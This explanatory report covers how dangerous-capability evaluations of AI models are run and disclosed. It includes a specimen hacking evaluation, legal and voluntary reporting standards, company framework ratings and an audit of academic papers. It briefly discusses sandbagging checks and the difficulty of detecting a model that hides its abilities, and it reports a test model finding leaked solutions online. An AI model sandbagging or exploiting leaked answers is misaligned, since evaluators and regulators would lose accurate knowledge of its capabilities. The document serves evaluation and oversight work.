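| Tasks | 200 private hacking tasks, each with a hidden string that proves success |
| Reference user | Three people with no professional hacking experience, $100 of computing per task and four months, using the public interface |
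| Model and access | Larch 3, version of May 4, helpful-only, with fine-tuning access |
| Methods | Six scaffolds and 25 prompts, compared on 60 separate tasks; four scaffolds did no better than the simplest; 640 staff hours |
| Budget | Up to 40 million tokens per attempt, costing $8 on average; 1,000 attempts, costing $8,000 |
| Rule for success | At least one success in five attempts |
| Interventions | None in the main test; 138 hints in a separate test, each logged with the time, the reason and the helper's name |
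| Exclusions and repairs | Two broken tasks removed before anyone saw results; 18 attempts rerun after crashes; three tasks counted as failures because the model had found the solutions online |
| Sandbagging check | After fine-tuning on 300 correct solutions to other tasks, the model solved 64 tasks instead of 62 |
| Over-elicitation check | With the same hints, an older and weaker model solved only one extra task |

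The testers then give four results, which they keep apart because each rests on different evidence.

| Result | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Observed score | 31% (62 of 200 tasks), up from 28% with 20 million tokens and 25% with 10 million | Direct measurement |
| Assisted score | 38% (76 of 200 tasks) | An expert, more skilled than the reference user, gave one hint on each unsolved task |
| Statistical bound | At most about 37% | 95% confidence, for the unassisted procedure on tasks of the same kind |
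| Judgement | The reference user could reach about 44% within four months | The statistical bound, plus 3 points for twice the tokens and 4 for better methods |

The developer would add safeguards, even though both measured scores and the statistical bound are below 40%. Readers would have thought the model was comfortably below the threshold if the developer had published only the 31%, and they might have mistaken the 44% for a measured score if it had published only that.

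Readers can also change the assumptions. The user's $100 per task would pay for five attempts of 80 million tokens, at about $16 each, so the testers allow for one doubling of the budget. They add 4 points for better methods because they assume that scores will rise by 1 point a month, as they did with the developer's earlier models. A reader who expects progress to be half as fast gets 42%, which doesn't change the decision.

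The testers leave the assisted score out of the judgement because the reference user has no expert to ask. If they also used a curve to forecast the success rate in 100 attempts, they would report that forecast with the judgement, since nobody made the 100 attempts. They could also sign a declaration like METR's that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically.

### What laws and voluntary standards require

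The EU has the broadest legal powers in this area. Its AI Act's obligations for general-purpose models with systemic risk have applied since August 2025. Riegler and colleagues explain that the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026 by requesting information, evaluating a model itself and, if necessary, restricting the model's availability.

Developers can demonstrate compliance by signing the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that sets out how they identify and manage severe risks. The Code also calls for state-of-the-art elicitation that at least matches what the malicious users in each risk scenario could do. This is close to the idea of a reference user, but the Code leaves important terms undefined. For example, it calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but, as Charnock and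 colleagues point out, does not specify what this means in practice.

California's law SB-53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that a company can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, though it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. Under such a rule, a company cannot violate its framework on elicitation if the framework makes no commitments about it.

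Voluntary standards are more specific about what to disclose. STREAM, a 2025 standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, covers the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test and the elicitation methods.

*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026), an audit of academic papers, proposes a newer checklist called VERSIO-AI. The audit was first posted in May 2026 and revised in September. The checklist's 13 items include the model version, test date, reasoning mode, tools, scaffold, prompts and number of runs. *Frontier Lag* suggests that journals reject a paper without review if it fails any of three core items, which would take about two sentences to satisfy. The checklist is still a draft, and the grounds for rejection differ between the audit and the separate specification. In the audit, the core items are the model version, the reasoning mode and whether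 a paper's claims fit the tier of model tested. The specification would reject papers over the model version and the test date.

The VERSIO-AI checklist is designed for papers about how well a named model did on a task. None of its 13 headings mentions a reference user, failed methods, human interventions, excluded runs, sandbagging or a safety margin. A paper could therefore satisfy the whole checklist and still give readers little basis for judging what the model cannot do.

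*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that regulators require developers to "publish a list of the assumptions being made" and justify each one, with outside experts reviewing the justifications. One assumption is that the testers adequately drew out the model's capabilities. Another is that a model that fails the test tasks would also fail the dangerous task they stand for. If a developer cannot justify its assumptions, the regulator could stop further development.

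Publishing assumptions is the more practical part of this proposal. It would be useful immediately, because developers would have to explain why they think their search was good enough. The power to halt development is much harder to apply. Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify their elicitation when testing for misuse, but they see no clear way to do so for harm that a model causes by acting on its own. A strict regulator might then have to stop every developer whose safety case relies on such tests.

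Cotra has a related worry that the current enthusiasm for "verifying" and "auditing" AI systems through outside audits may be premature, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether these systems might try to undermine human control. An auditor can confirm that testers filled in every row of the reporting list, but nobody yet knows how to show that the tests would have revealed a model that hides its abilities.

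### What companies promise

In its study of companies' frameworks, the organisation SaferAI rated 12 of them against 65 criteria. To get full marks for justifying its elicitation, a company has to explain why its methods would give an upper bound on what potential attackers could get from the model, and include details such as the amount of computation used for fine-tuning. Another criterion is whether the company accounts for improvements that users might find after the test, for example by adding a margin.

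| Company | Justifies its elicitation | Accounts for later improvements |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 90% | 25% |
| Anthropic | 75% | 50% |
| Microsoft | 75% | 50% |
| G42 | 50% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 50% | 25% |
| Meta | 50% | 25% |
| Amazon | 25% | 0% |
| NVIDIA | 0% | 10% |
| Cohere, Magic, Naver and xAI | 0% | 0% |

The best companies did much better on the first criterion than on the second. A company can satisfy the first by describing methods it already uses, but for the second it has to estimate what other people will discover. Companies did worst on a third criterion, a commitment to let outside evaluators write up their findings without interference, on which all 12 scored 0%.

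SaferAI rated only the commitments in companies' frameworks, not the reports they publish with each model. OpenAI's 90% therefore does not show that its tests come close to the worst case, and a company with 0% may test harder than it says. The ratings also involve judgement, and SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework. Anthropic replaced its framework in February 2026, after the assessment had closed, so its scores apply to an older version.

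### What academic papers disclose

Gringras and Salahshoor searched a database of academic work for papers about language models that appeared between January 2022 and April 2026, and found 112,303 records. They used a DeepSeek model to screen the titles and abstracts, which left 18,574 papers that tested a named model in a field such as medicine, law, coding or education. They then compared the best model in each paper with the best one available at the time of the test, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

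The median paper tested a model 10.45 points behind the best available, and this gap was growing by about 4 points a year. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart.

The size of the gap is uncertain because only 18.4% of the papers whose full text Gringras and Salahshoor could analyse give the date of their tests. For the rest, they assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. Other assumptions gave median gaps between 3.8 and 14.8 points, and the median gap among papers that did give a date was only 3.5 points.

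Papers were even less informative about the test procedure:

- Of the papers that tested a model with a reasoning mode, 21.2% said whether it was on.
- Of those that tested a model able to use tools, 5.6% said whether it had any.
- Only 1.2% disclosed every setting that applied to their model. Among papers from 2026 the figure was 3%.

Despite this, an estimated 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general instead of about the models tested. Two people labelled 231 papers to check the automated reading. They sometimes disagreed, and the estimate is 50.2% or 58.6% depending on whose labels are used.

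Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate how much the missing details could matter by starting from Claude Opus 4.6's score of 80.8% on SWE-bench Verified and estimating the effect of nine downgrades, such as an older model, no tools and a poorer scaffold. Together, the downgrades reduce the score to an estimated 9.9%. This figure is only a rough illustration, because six of the nine effects are estimated from the nearest available comparisons and some downgrades change the model and the procedure together.

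The audit is limited as evidence about safety testing because most of the papers cover everyday professional uses of AI, and the developers and institutes that test for dangerous capabilities may report their methods better. Gringras and Salahshoor also did not rerun any tests, so they cannot say how many conclusions would change with a newer model or a better procedure. They found no clear sign that papers with negative conclusions had tested weaker models than papers with positive ones. But the reporting failures are well documented, and because of them a reader often cannot tell whether a poor result came from the model or from how the researchers used it.

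### Publishing scores as lower bounds

Riegler and colleagues propose that developers "publish capability as a lower bound with the elicitation conditions disclosed". The developer of Larch 3 would report that the model can solve at least 31% of the tasks with a stated scaffold, budget and number of attempts, rather than just that it scored 31%. Developers that keep a model on their own servers would also have to watch how users get results from it. Those that publish the weights would have to finish their elicitation tests before release, because they have no control over the model afterwards.

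This wording would take almost no effort to adopt and would discourage readers from treating a score as a ceiling. But a tester who tries a plain prompt once and gets 2% can honestly publish "at least 2%", which doesn't help anyone decide whether to release the model. The wording gives testers no reason to search more thoroughly, and it doesn't indicate how much higher W might be. A developer that wants to support a release decision still has to add a judgement like the one in the specimen.

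The label can also be wrong. If the model found leaked solutions, or the testers picked the luckiest of 20 setups, the published score may be higher than the user could get. The "nine out of nine" result is a lower bound only for people who have that scaffold. A reader needs most of the items on the reporting list to judge whether "at least" is justified.

Riegler and colleagues argue that whoever controls a system should have the duty to assess it, which may be the builder of the scaffold rather than the developer of the model. EU guidance treats someone who modifies a model as its provider only if the modification takes more than about a third of the computing power used for the original training. Building a scaffold takes no training, so a security company whose scaffold doubles a model's hacking score may have no clear duty to tell anyone. Riegler and colleagues intend the duty for people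 who publish or rely on capability figures, since criminals would ignore it.

### Objections to fuller reporting

A detailed report could help the people it is meant to guard against. If the developer of Larch 3 published its best scaffold and prompts, attackers would get the benefit of 640 hours of expert work. Even the list of failed methods would help them avoid approaches that don't work. Barnett and Thiergart make an exception for this risk, saying that developers should release their assumptions and justifications only where this is safe.

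The developer can publish most of what a reader needs without showing attackers how to repeat the work. It can report the number of scaffolds, the hours spent and the points gained, and give the code and prompts to a government institute. Attackers can still learn from the figures, since a large gain from a new scaffold shows that scaffolds are worth their time. In biology, naming the step that stopped a model could reveal even more. The larger problem is that the developer decides what is too dangerous to publish, and readers cannot tell whether it left something out to protect the public or itself. The developer could mark each omission in the public version, and an outside reviewer who has seen the full text could confirm the reason for it.

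Companies also have trade secrets. NTIA's *AI System Access for Researchers and Other Third Parties*, part of a 2024 US government report, warns that outside access can endanger these secrets and the controls that prevent misuse. It suggests that researchers work through a programming interface, which lets them use a system without getting a copy. This protects the weights but may rule out the fine-tuning a worst-case test needs.

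Evaluators also have secrets to protect, because a private set of questions loses its value once developers can train on it. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that testing arrangements have to protect both developers and evaluators. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, describe a Google DeepMind pilot that tries to do this with cryptographically secure environments.

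Another solution is to let outsiders see confidential information inside the company. On November 16, 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September.

Confidential access helps the public only if people can find out what the assessors saw and were free to say. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter signed by more than 100 people, asks that evaluators keep full editorial control, take no payment that depends on their findings, and disclose their methods, their results, the nature of their access and the terms of the evaluation. It also asks companies to let evaluators explain where they disagree with one another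 or with the company's staff. Few of the items on the reporting list are trade secrets, and a company reveals little that is sensitive by publishing its reference user, the number of attempts, the rule for success or the runs it excluded.

The form is long, but small evaluators could complete it because it covers what testers did, and "not done" is an acceptable entry. A university group that spent $200 on one attempt at each of 50 tasks could fill it in in an afternoon, because the evaluation software already records the model version, prompts, tokens and results. It would report that it had no fine-tuning access and did not check for sandbagging.

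How much the group has to report also depends on its claim. To show that a model can break into a practice server, it needs to report only the model version, the setup, any help the model had, and the checks for leaked answers and faulty grading. A developer that claims no criminal group could use its model to break into such a server needs to report everything on the list, and it usually has far more money and staff to do so.
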